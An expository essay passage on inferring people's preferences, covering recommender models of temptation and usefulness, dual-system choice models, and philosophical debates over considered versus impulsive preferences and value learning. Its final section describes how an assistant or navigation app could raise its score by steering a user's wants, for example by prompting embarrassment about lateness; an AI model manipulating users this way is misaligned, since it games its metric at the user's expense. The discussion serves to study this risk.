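Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for the missing evidence in whether people come back. They suppose that a moreish session makes a user likely to return soon but that this effect fades quickly, while a useful session has a longer effect. They model her visits with a Hawkes process, in which each visit temporarily raises the rate of later ones:

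visit rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁ · exp(−β₁t) + α₂β₂ · exp(−β₂t))

The sum runs over her past visits, t is the time since each one, and μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. α₁ and α₂ are the numbers of extra visits a session triggers through impulse and through usefulness, and both depend on what she watched. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how quickly each effect fades, and β₁ is assumed to be larger.

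In most of the simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If we measure time in days and give both effects an α of 0.25, the impulsive effect is four times as strong as the useful one immediately after a session, but only a fifth as strong a day later. A learner can therefore use quick returns to estimate mainly the impulsive effect and later returns to estimate the useful one.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform could identify both parts from enough visits if certain conditions hold. The decay rates must differ, the sessions must vary enough in content, and the platform must know each item's features. The items it shows must also not depend on when she visited before. Many real feeds would break this last condition because they adapt to their users' activity.

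In simulations, recommending items by the estimated useful part gave users the highest possible benefit. Recommending by a mixture of both parts, which stood in for engagement, gave them much less whenever usefulness and moreishness conflicted. The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, and the learner had plenty of data, including 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each from a single user in one experiment. Someone who opened an app five times a day would need about 560 years to produce that many sessions, although a platform could pool the records of similar users.

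Real people come back for reasons that the model leaves out. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction, so their model would count a smoker's repeated visits to the tobacconist as a sign of lasting usefulness. Habits can also keep people coming back, as the field experiment on phone use suggested. People may also stop using an app because it was useful, for example once they have learned enough Spanish from it to chat with their neighbours. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that usefulness and long-term use tend to go together, and expect their method to be directionally correct on average. The method could not separate impulse from usefulness when they gave both the same decay rate.

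### Ratings and choices together

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) opens with a story about one of its authors, whose first DVD order from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film nearly four hours long. The author returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. The film was equally good both times, but there were fewer alternatives on the plane.

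In one model, each item has an enrichment score, u, for its inherent value to the user, and a temptation score, v, for its immediate appeal. The user chooses the option with the highest λu + (1 − λ)v, where λ is the weight on enrichment. When she rates an item afterwards, she uses the same formula with a larger λ, which reflects the assumption that people think more carefully when they rate than when they choose.

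With both kinds of data, a learner can solve for an item's enrichment and temptation. Suppose λ is 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, and a documentary has a choice score of 3 and a rating score of 7. Its enrichment must then be 9 and its temptation 1. A real platform wouldn't know the weights or see choice scores directly, so Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights and scores together from many users' clicks and ratings. They also assume that the platform can learn, perhaps from short surveys, how enriching people's other activities are on average.

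The platform needs this because the best recommendation depends on what the user would otherwise do. Suppose it can offer her either the documentary or a popular science show that scores 6 for both enrichment and temptation. With λ at 0.25, the show's choice score is 6.

| What she would do otherwise | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | If offered the documentary | If offered the show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
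| Gamble online | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | She gambles and gets 1 | She watches the show and gets 6 |
| Study for an exam | 10 | 3 | 4.75 | She studies and gets 10 | She watches the show and gets 6 |

The platform should use the show to tempt her away from gambling, but when she has an exam it should offer only the documentary, which she will ignore. Anwar and colleagues prove that when the scores are fully known, it is best to choose each recommendation this way, by the enrichment the user will actually get.

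In simulations with 1,000 users, their method beat four simpler ones, including one that recommended whatever was most enriching. They also tested it on 32 million real film ratings. The data did not record what people had been offered, so they simulated the clicks, and they assumed that temptation had no influence on the ratings. The test therefore provides no independent evidence that ratings show what people want on reflection.

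### Reading two systems from lunch orders

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, need no ratings or requests for commitment, only choices from overlapping menus. Reflection decides with probability α and always picks the option it ranks highest. Otherwise impulse decides, and picks each option in proportion to a weight, w:

P(x) = α × (1 if x is the best option on the menu, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × w(x) / Σ w(y)

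The impulsive part of the model uses the formula that Luce published in 1959, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its weight. Suppose a woman chooses 40 per cent of her lunches by reflection, preferring salad to fruit and fruit to a burger. She chooses the rest on impulse, with weights of 1 for salad, 1 for fruit and 3 for the burger. From a menu of salad and burger, she picks salad with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/4, or 55 per cent. Adding fruit to the menu lowers this to 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/5, or 52 per cent.

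| Menu | Salad | Fruit | Burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad and burger | 55% | – | 45% |
| Salad and fruit | 70% | 30% | – |
| Fruit and burger | – | 55% | 45% |
| All three | 52% | 12% | 36% |

A learner that sees only these percentages can recover both parts:

1. Adding fruit to the menu raises the odds of salad against the burger from 1.22 to 1.44, and adding the burger raises the odds of salad against fruit from 2.33 to 4.33. Impulse alone would leave these odds unchanged. Only the option that reflection ranks highest gains against each rival in this way, so that option must be salad.
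2. When salad is on the menu, reflection never picks fruit or the burger. Their shares of 12 and 36 per cent therefore come from impulse alone, which must weight them 1 to 3.
3. With those weights, impulse would pick fruit over the burger 25 per cent of the time. She picks it 55 per cent of the time, so reflection must prefer fruit, and α + (1 − α) × 0.25 = 0.55. This gives an α of 0.4.
4. Reflection accounts for 40 of the 55 per cent that salad gets against the burger. Impulse supplies the other 15 per cent out of its 60, or a quarter, so it weights salad to burger 1 to 3.

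The result can contradict a simple count of choices. In an example from Masatlioglu and Vu, a person chooses one option less often than its rivals in every observed menu of two or three options. The changes in her choice frequencies between menus imply that she ranks this option highest on reflection, but that reflection determines only a fifth of her choices and impulse usually leads her to something else. The model predicts that she would choose this option most often from a menu of four.

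The shifts are small, so the method needs a lot of data. In the lunch example, the learner would need about 1,250 lunches from each of the two menus for the change in the odds of salad against the burger to be twice its standard error. Her tastes and the share of lunches that reflection decides would have to stay the same throughout. Masatlioglu and Vu found that their model fitted data on choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard models did. This supports the model's way of combining two parts, but a good fit can't show that one of them is reflection.

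### Which part speaks for the person?

These models can separate two influences on behaviour if their assumptions hold. They also need a rule for deciding which influence is the person's considered preference, and that rule is built into each model.

| Model | Evidence it uses | What it treats as the considered preference |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Routes past temptations | Value before discounting |
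| Gul and Pesendorfer | Choices between menus | The ranking of options when each is the only one available |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Choices under varied conditions | Whatever survives in the choices that the analyst keeps |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Session length plus other evidence | The benefit to system 2 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Return visits | The effect that fades slowly |
| Anwar and colleagues | Choices and ratings | The score that counts for more in ratings |
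| Masatlioglu and Vu | Choices from overlapping menus | The part that always follows one ranking |

Changing the rule can reverse the conclusion without changing how well the model fits the data. In the documentary example, suppose people put more weight on enrichment when they choose than when they rate, perhaps because they rate films to impress their friends. If we swap the two values of λ, the same data imply an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 9. The predicted clicks and ratings stay the same, but a platform that wanted to enrich the user would stop recommending the documentary.

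The lunch model has the same problem. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that its steady part could instead be a ranking someone recommended to the person, which she follows 40 per cent of the time. It could also be a habit. Suppose a man orders a burger without thinking whenever he is tired, and on other days thinks carefully and chooses something different each time. The model would label the burger habit as reflection because it is consistent, and his actual reflection as impulse because it varies.

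Even a deliberate request to remove an option may not express a considered preference. The first commuter could block the scenic road on a Sunday evening because she is anxious about work, then be glad on Monday that the block failed. She made the choice in advance, but without informed reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they take system 2's point of view. Anwar and colleagues use "enrichment" to mean stated preferences, long-term benefits or any other intrinsic value, though a person's stated preferences may conflict with her long-term benefit.

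A learner could combine several kinds of evidence to find out where the models disagree. If the commuter blocks the fast road on Sundays, rates her scenic drives more highly and keeps returning to them for years, then the models based on commitment, ratings and return visits all favour the scenic road. Their agreement is better evidence than any one of them alone, unless all three have a common cause, such as a belief she grew up with that hurrying is a vice. If she blocks the fast road and rates it poorly but has gone back to it for ten years, the return visits favour the fast road and the other evidence favours the scenic one. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption, and philosophers disagree about whether the reflective self should take priority.

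## Arguments about which preferences count

If a commuter asks her car on Sunday to take the scenic road the next day, but on Monday asks for the fast road, the car can't obey both requests. According to a long tradition in philosophy, it should obey the Sunday request, because people have views about their own desires and that request reflects hers.

### The case for considered preferences

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has a second-order volition. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate on her work.

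Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who each want to take the drug and also want not to. The unwilling addict wants to act on the second desire, so when she takes the drug, she acts on a desire she disowns. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't mind which desire he acts on. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university course page, quotes Frankfurt's remark that a wanton "does not care about his will". Both addicts might take the drug equally often, so a machine that inferred what they wanted from how often they took it would supply them both, but only the wanton would be content with that.

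Frankfurt wanted to explain what makes someone a person with free will. Concluding that satisfying her second-order volitions is good for her requires a further argument, since these can also rest on ignorance. The commuter might want to want the scenic road only because she once read, wrongly, that slow driving prevents heart attacks.

In informed-desire accounts, the preferences that count are those a person would have with correct information. Richard Brandt's test, published in 1979, was whether a desire would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts. John Harsanyi, an economist, distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing.

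In 1986 Peter Railton treated the informed self as an adviser, asking what it would want for the actual person rather than for itself. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. What the informed self wants for itself may not help someone who knows less. For example, a commuter who knew every road in the county would want her actual self to carry a map, even though she wouldn't need one herself.

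Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies similar reasoning to machines far more capable than people. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B but wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Giving him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision and the choice of box B his volition.

In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and justifies this by saying that Steve is dangerous. A machine that can read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up this justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition, even though Fred knows where Steve is and what a bullet would do.

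Yudkowsky proposed that a machine acting for humanity as a whole should start from what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they can't be predicted. The wishes might include replacing this procedure with another.

Christiano proposed another definition, in which the machine's goal is whatever a person would decide on after long deliberation. He imagined a person in a safe simulated environment, with as much time and computing power as she needs, who eventually writes down what the machine should aim for. The machine estimates what she would write and acts on that estimate, without running the simulation.

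These proposals make inference harder, because a record of the commuter's driving contains choices that her present preferences helped to produce, but none made by the person she would be after years of thought.

### Where reflection might lead

Reflection may not lead a person to a single answer. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and would need years of education before he could say how he would want someone to program a powerful AI. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible versions of Fred would probably write different programs.

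The order in which someone hears arguments could change the values they end up with. In the discussion below Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), a reader suggests he would have different values now if he had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer. Shah agrees that hearing one convincing moral argument rather than another could lead someone to different goals. The reader hopes most orders would still lead him to roughly what he already considers most important. Nobody has the evidence to say how often this is true. In the experiment on major life decisions, two AI agents with the same general aims led people to reflect in different terms within a single conversation.

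Suppose a machine could simulate the commuter's deliberation many times, and she chose the scenic road in 60 per cent of the runs and the fast road in the rest. The 60 per cent would depend on which arguments the programmers showed her and in what order. If they changed the arguments, the road she chose in most runs might change too.

Yudkowsky proposes measuring the disagreement and doing less when there is more of it. He calls unpredictability in a person's volition "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". For example, someone's wishes are muddled if she would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if she didn't get one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the present person, who would readily agree with it at a short distance but find it incomprehensible at a long one.

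Yudkowsky suggests that spread and distance should weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than they weaken a warning. If our distant descendants will probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, a machine shouldn't press people to eat it now, but perhaps it should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. He soon came to see these rules as optional additions to his proposal. This caution also doesn't help a car that has to take one of two roads by eight o'clock.

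Another worry is that the idealised self may be so distant from the present person as to be a stranger. Yudkowsky doubts whether today's Fred would recognise any version of himself who could program an AI. When one person helps another, Yudkowsky thinks the helper should stop extrapolating at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions are needed for machines.

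Railton partly answers this worry by requiring the informed self to consider the actual person's situation. But the informed self must still care about that person. If ten years of study turned the commuter into someone who despised office work, her informed self might advise her to resign, and her present self could reasonably ask why she should listen.

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises a problem of circularity. Someone has to decide which changes to a person count as improvements. More information seems safe, but whether more patience, less anger, or a year in a monastery would be an improvement depends on values. If the commuter's present self decides, her present attitudes have the final authority after all, but we can't ask her idealised self until we know which self is the idealised one.

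Carlsmith also worries that the view is too passive, because it treats a person's values as facts about what she would conclude, when she partly has to decide what sort of person to be. He ends up with the more modest position that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and can choose how much authority to give a hypothetical version of themselves. A car could therefore ask the commuter how far her Sunday plans should bind her on Monday, though her answer might depend on which day it asked.

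### The case for impulse

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate to distinguish overruling a real desire from correcting an error. They write that "the child's wish to eat chocolate is not a mistake", even though the parent may be right about the child's diet. The chocolate really is pleasant, and the wish makes sense given every reason the child can understand. Infante and colleagues do not argue that the child should have the chocolate.

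The stronger claim is that impulses are sometimes right when reflection is wrong. Philosophers often discuss Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who has helped Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of the people around him, and when he thinks it over he concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, but when the moment comes he can't do it. A learner that gave priority to his considered judgement would help him betray his friend.

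Ordinary self-control can also go too far. The marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found in 2006 that people's guilt about indulging tends to fade over the years, while their regret about missing pleasures tends to grow. Someone who always sticks to her earlier plans may later wish she had sometimes done what she felt like at the time.

One objection to counting impulses as preferences is that other people can manufacture them. The makers of a video feed can strengthen a user's urge to keep watching without making the videos any better. A defender of impulses can reply that pleasure deserves weight but an urge without pleasure does not. A child eating chocolate enjoys it, whereas someone two hours into a feed may be enjoying very little. This distinction makes behaviour less useful as evidence, because people may choose to watch another clip whether or not they enjoy it.

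Those who favour considered preferences can accept much of this. A person may decide on reflection that she wants to leave her Saturdays unplanned and follow her whims, and an informed Huck might see that what he had learned about slavery was wrong. The disagreement remains when someone knows the facts, thinks carefully and still condemns an impulse that other people admire. Deciding whether her considered view or her impulse is right requires a judgement about what is good for her or for others, and we cannot derive that judgement from her plans or her impulses.

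### Whether there is a preference to find

Psychologists have found many cases in which people seem to make up a preference when asked for one. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a likely small win and a bet with an unlikely large win. Many chose the likely win but put a higher price on the unlikely one.

Infante and colleagues discuss a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Some students could choose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and could sell it for the same sums. Every student would leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among those who chose and $7.12 among those who sold. In another experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Whatever time of day the snack would arrive, more of them picked an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon,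 when they were probably hungry.

These differences are hard to defend, but it is also hard to say which answer is mistaken. Being told that a mug is already yours is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. That doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Many economists try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it assumes a perfectly consistent, rational agent trapped inside a shell of human psychology. Economists have found plenty of evidence about the shell but have no psychological account of how the agent reaches its decisions.

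Infante and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe except that he has perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better for him overall, he has no preference between the two foods. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of reasoning that he would break by following it. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices as dependent on how the food is arranged as before.

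Reflection can remove an inconsistency without revealing an answer that was there all along. The statistician Leonard Savage found this when he considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

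Like many people, Savage preferred the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. These preferences broke the axioms of his own theory of rational choice, so he imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided every prize. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so he ignored them. On the other 11, both choices were between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the certain prize, changed his second answer, and felt that he had corrected an error.

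Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage revising his second choice, but they see no reason to think his reasoning leads to the only correct answer. He could have given more weight to his original feeling about the second choice and changed the first one instead.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification was among those Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticised, replied that purification does not require an inner agent. If someone cares about her health but eats a lot of sugar and regrets it each time, he argued, we can say, without describing any mechanism inside her, what she would choose if she were consistent. In their answer, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

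We can make Hausman's reply more precise by looking for the smallest change that would make a person's attitudes consistent. This works for the woman who regrets the sugar, because most of her attitudes already agree. It doesn't work for someone who would pay at most $3 for a mug but wouldn't sell it for less than $7, because raising her buying price by $4 or lowering her selling price by $4 would make her consistent, and the two changes are equally small.

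The evidence for constructed preferences has limits too. Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are uncontroversial, such as when a household chooses an energy tariff that costs more for the same supply. A commuter who thinks the fast road is clear when it is blocked makes the same sort of mistake. And a preference that shifts with the wording of a question may still lie within a narrow range. The students disagreed about the price of a mug, but they would almost certainly all have preferred a mug to a paper cup.

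Infante and colleagues suggest calling some of this work regularisation. A doctor choosing for an unconscious patient may need to turn the patient's inconsistent survey answers into consistent numbers, but she need not claim that those numbers were already in the patient's mind. An inferred reward function could likewise be treated as a usable summary of how someone chooses, and a machine that acted on it would then have less reason to overrule that person when the two disagreed.

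### Values and roles instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree that people construct their preferences, but think they construct them from reasons. A preference only ranks one option above another. The reasons behind it involve richer ideas, such as health, beauty or honesty, which both describe an option and judge it.

They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs these judgements, and then acts. Suppose the commuter gives the scenic road 8 for calm and 4 for punctuality, and the fast road 3 for calm and 9 for punctuality. On Sunday she counts calm double, so the scenic road wins by 20 to 15. On Monday she counts punctuality double, so the fast road wins by 21 to 16. Her preference has reversed even though her values have stayed the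 same. A learner that modelled her values separately from their weights could look for a third road that scored 8 for each, which she would choose on either day.

Sometimes people can't complete the second stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding $10 to one option would decide the matter, and it obviously wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and either one number is higher or the two are equal.

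Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think it is reasonable to learn a reward function for buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade off their values. For a general-purpose assistant, they would use the standards of a good assistant as the target instead of the user's preferences. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what she wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pushing her towards one. It respects her values, which can take priority over what she asks for in the moment, and lets them develop without manipulating her. It also considers other people, and might refuse to help her harm them.

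They argue that developers already do something like this. The people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless. They apply a standard someone gave them, which may differ from what they would want as users.

Applying this standard still requires deciding which preferences count. An assistant that puts the commuter's values above her immediate request has to tell them apart, and she might say that punctuality is one of her values. People also disagree about what a good assistant would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of standards, and think the people affected should agree on them. They accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences.

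A system's role can still determine what it should do without establishing what someone really wants. Drivers and a navigation company might agree that the app will keep a block a driver set on Sunday, remind her of it on Monday, and lift it if she still insists after two minutes. This rule gives both her Sunday and Monday requests some influence, and she knows in advance how the app will treat them.

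### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much these disagreements matter depends on what a machine is meant to learn. Christiano introduced the distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning. Narrow value learning aims to find out what someone wants within a limited task, such as driving to work. Ambitious value learning aims to learn everything she cares about, in enough detail that a machine could pursue it better than she can.

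Shah's definition of the ambitious version allows impractical methods, because the first question is whether it could work in principle. The learner has unlimited computing power and can observe how a person would behave in any simulated situation, including one where she has false memories of her life. A reader objects that someone with a different past would be a different person with different values. He suggests the learner first find out how she would like to live while she works out her values, and then learn only from lives of that kind.

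Shah replied that this still relies on a model of human error, which assumes that people can be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thought this might be better than most such models, but that it could be wrong. For example, people might say they want to be free of an AI's influence when they would be better off hearing its arguments. He expected ambitious value learning to be difficult and doubted that researchers should aim for it.

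Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more hopeful about modelling people's errors. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, so that a habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. This assumption might rule out some of the absurd explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It also gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer, so a learner that used it would already favour considered preferences over momentary ones.

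An ambitious learner also has to predict what people want in situations that none of them has been in. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he has never had the chance to show by his behaviour that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. Yet anyone can infer it, because they know that he values his health. He argues that machines could similarly infer values from other values, by learning what a person thinks leads to what. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

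V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much she values the outcome for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much she believes o changes her prospects for another outcome, x, multiplied by how much x matters to her. Suppose Miriam doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, but avoiding flu is worth 100 units to her. If she believes a vaccine would cut her chance of catching flu from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, being vaccinated is worth 6 units to her. A learner given her beliefs could calculate this before she had ever visited a clinic, and could infer from the visit how much she minds flu.

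De Font-Reaulx thinks this structure could help a machine anticipate people's attitudes to new technologies and unprecedented disasters. But the learner has to know which values are basic and which only serve others, and behaviour in one environment often can't show this. The second commuter's record is consistent with either a wish to sleep or a love of scenery for its own sake. The learner also needs to know the person's beliefs, which may be false. If Miriam wrongly thinks that the vaccine raises her chance of flu from 10 per cent to 12, the formula gives vaccination a value of −2. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should go by what someone wants or what they would want if their beliefs were accurate. His own example is a smoker who wouldn't smoke if he knew the risks.

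A system that learns preferences for only one task avoids most of these problems. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn its passenger's views on unrelated subjects such as democracy or scorpions. But a person's preferences on Sunday can still conflict with their preferences on Monday, even in a task as small as choosing a road.

### When the learner changes the preference

All these positions become harder to apply if the machine influences what the person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how this could happen even if nobody intends it. An assistant that adds up its rewards across many instructions has an incentive to steer its user towards instructions that are easier to satisfy.

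Suppose designers score a navigation app by how often it gives a commuter the kind of drive she currently wants. It can provide a calm drive on 70 per cent of days and a quick one on 95 per cent. If it asks her every morning how much being late would embarrass her, she may start to want speed, and the app's score would rise from 70 to 95 without any improvement in its routes. Scoring the app by what she wanted at the start would remove the incentive to change her preferences, but it would create an incentive to keep them from changing, even if she had learned something important.

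A learner with no such incentive can still create the preference it reports. The formula for information gain assumes that her reward function existed before the question and isn't changed by it. Suppose she has never thought about whether she prefers the lake branch or the village branch of the scenic road. When the app prompts her to choose, she picks the lake more or less at random, and from then on she thinks of herself as someone who likes the lake. Her next twenty answers are all consistent with that. The learner will predict her choices very well, and it will treat their consistency as strong evidence of a taste she had all along.

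The app could test for this effect by asking some drivers what they would give up to keep a scenic drive and others what they would give up to gain one. If the answers differed as much as the prices of the mugs did, the designers would know that the wording was affecting them. They would still have to decide which influences are acceptable. Telling the commuter that the lake road has reopened will change what she wants, and hardly anyone would object. Telling her every day that her colleagues arrive before her also gives her true information, but more people might object to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant should allow values to change in legitimate ways and avoid manipulating them, but they acknowledge that nobody has found an obvious way to distinguish the two.

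The problem remains even if an app never asks users what they prefer. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, and that some people living under oppression learn to want very little. If an app has sent the commuter down the fast road every day for ten years, she may no longer think of wanting anything else.
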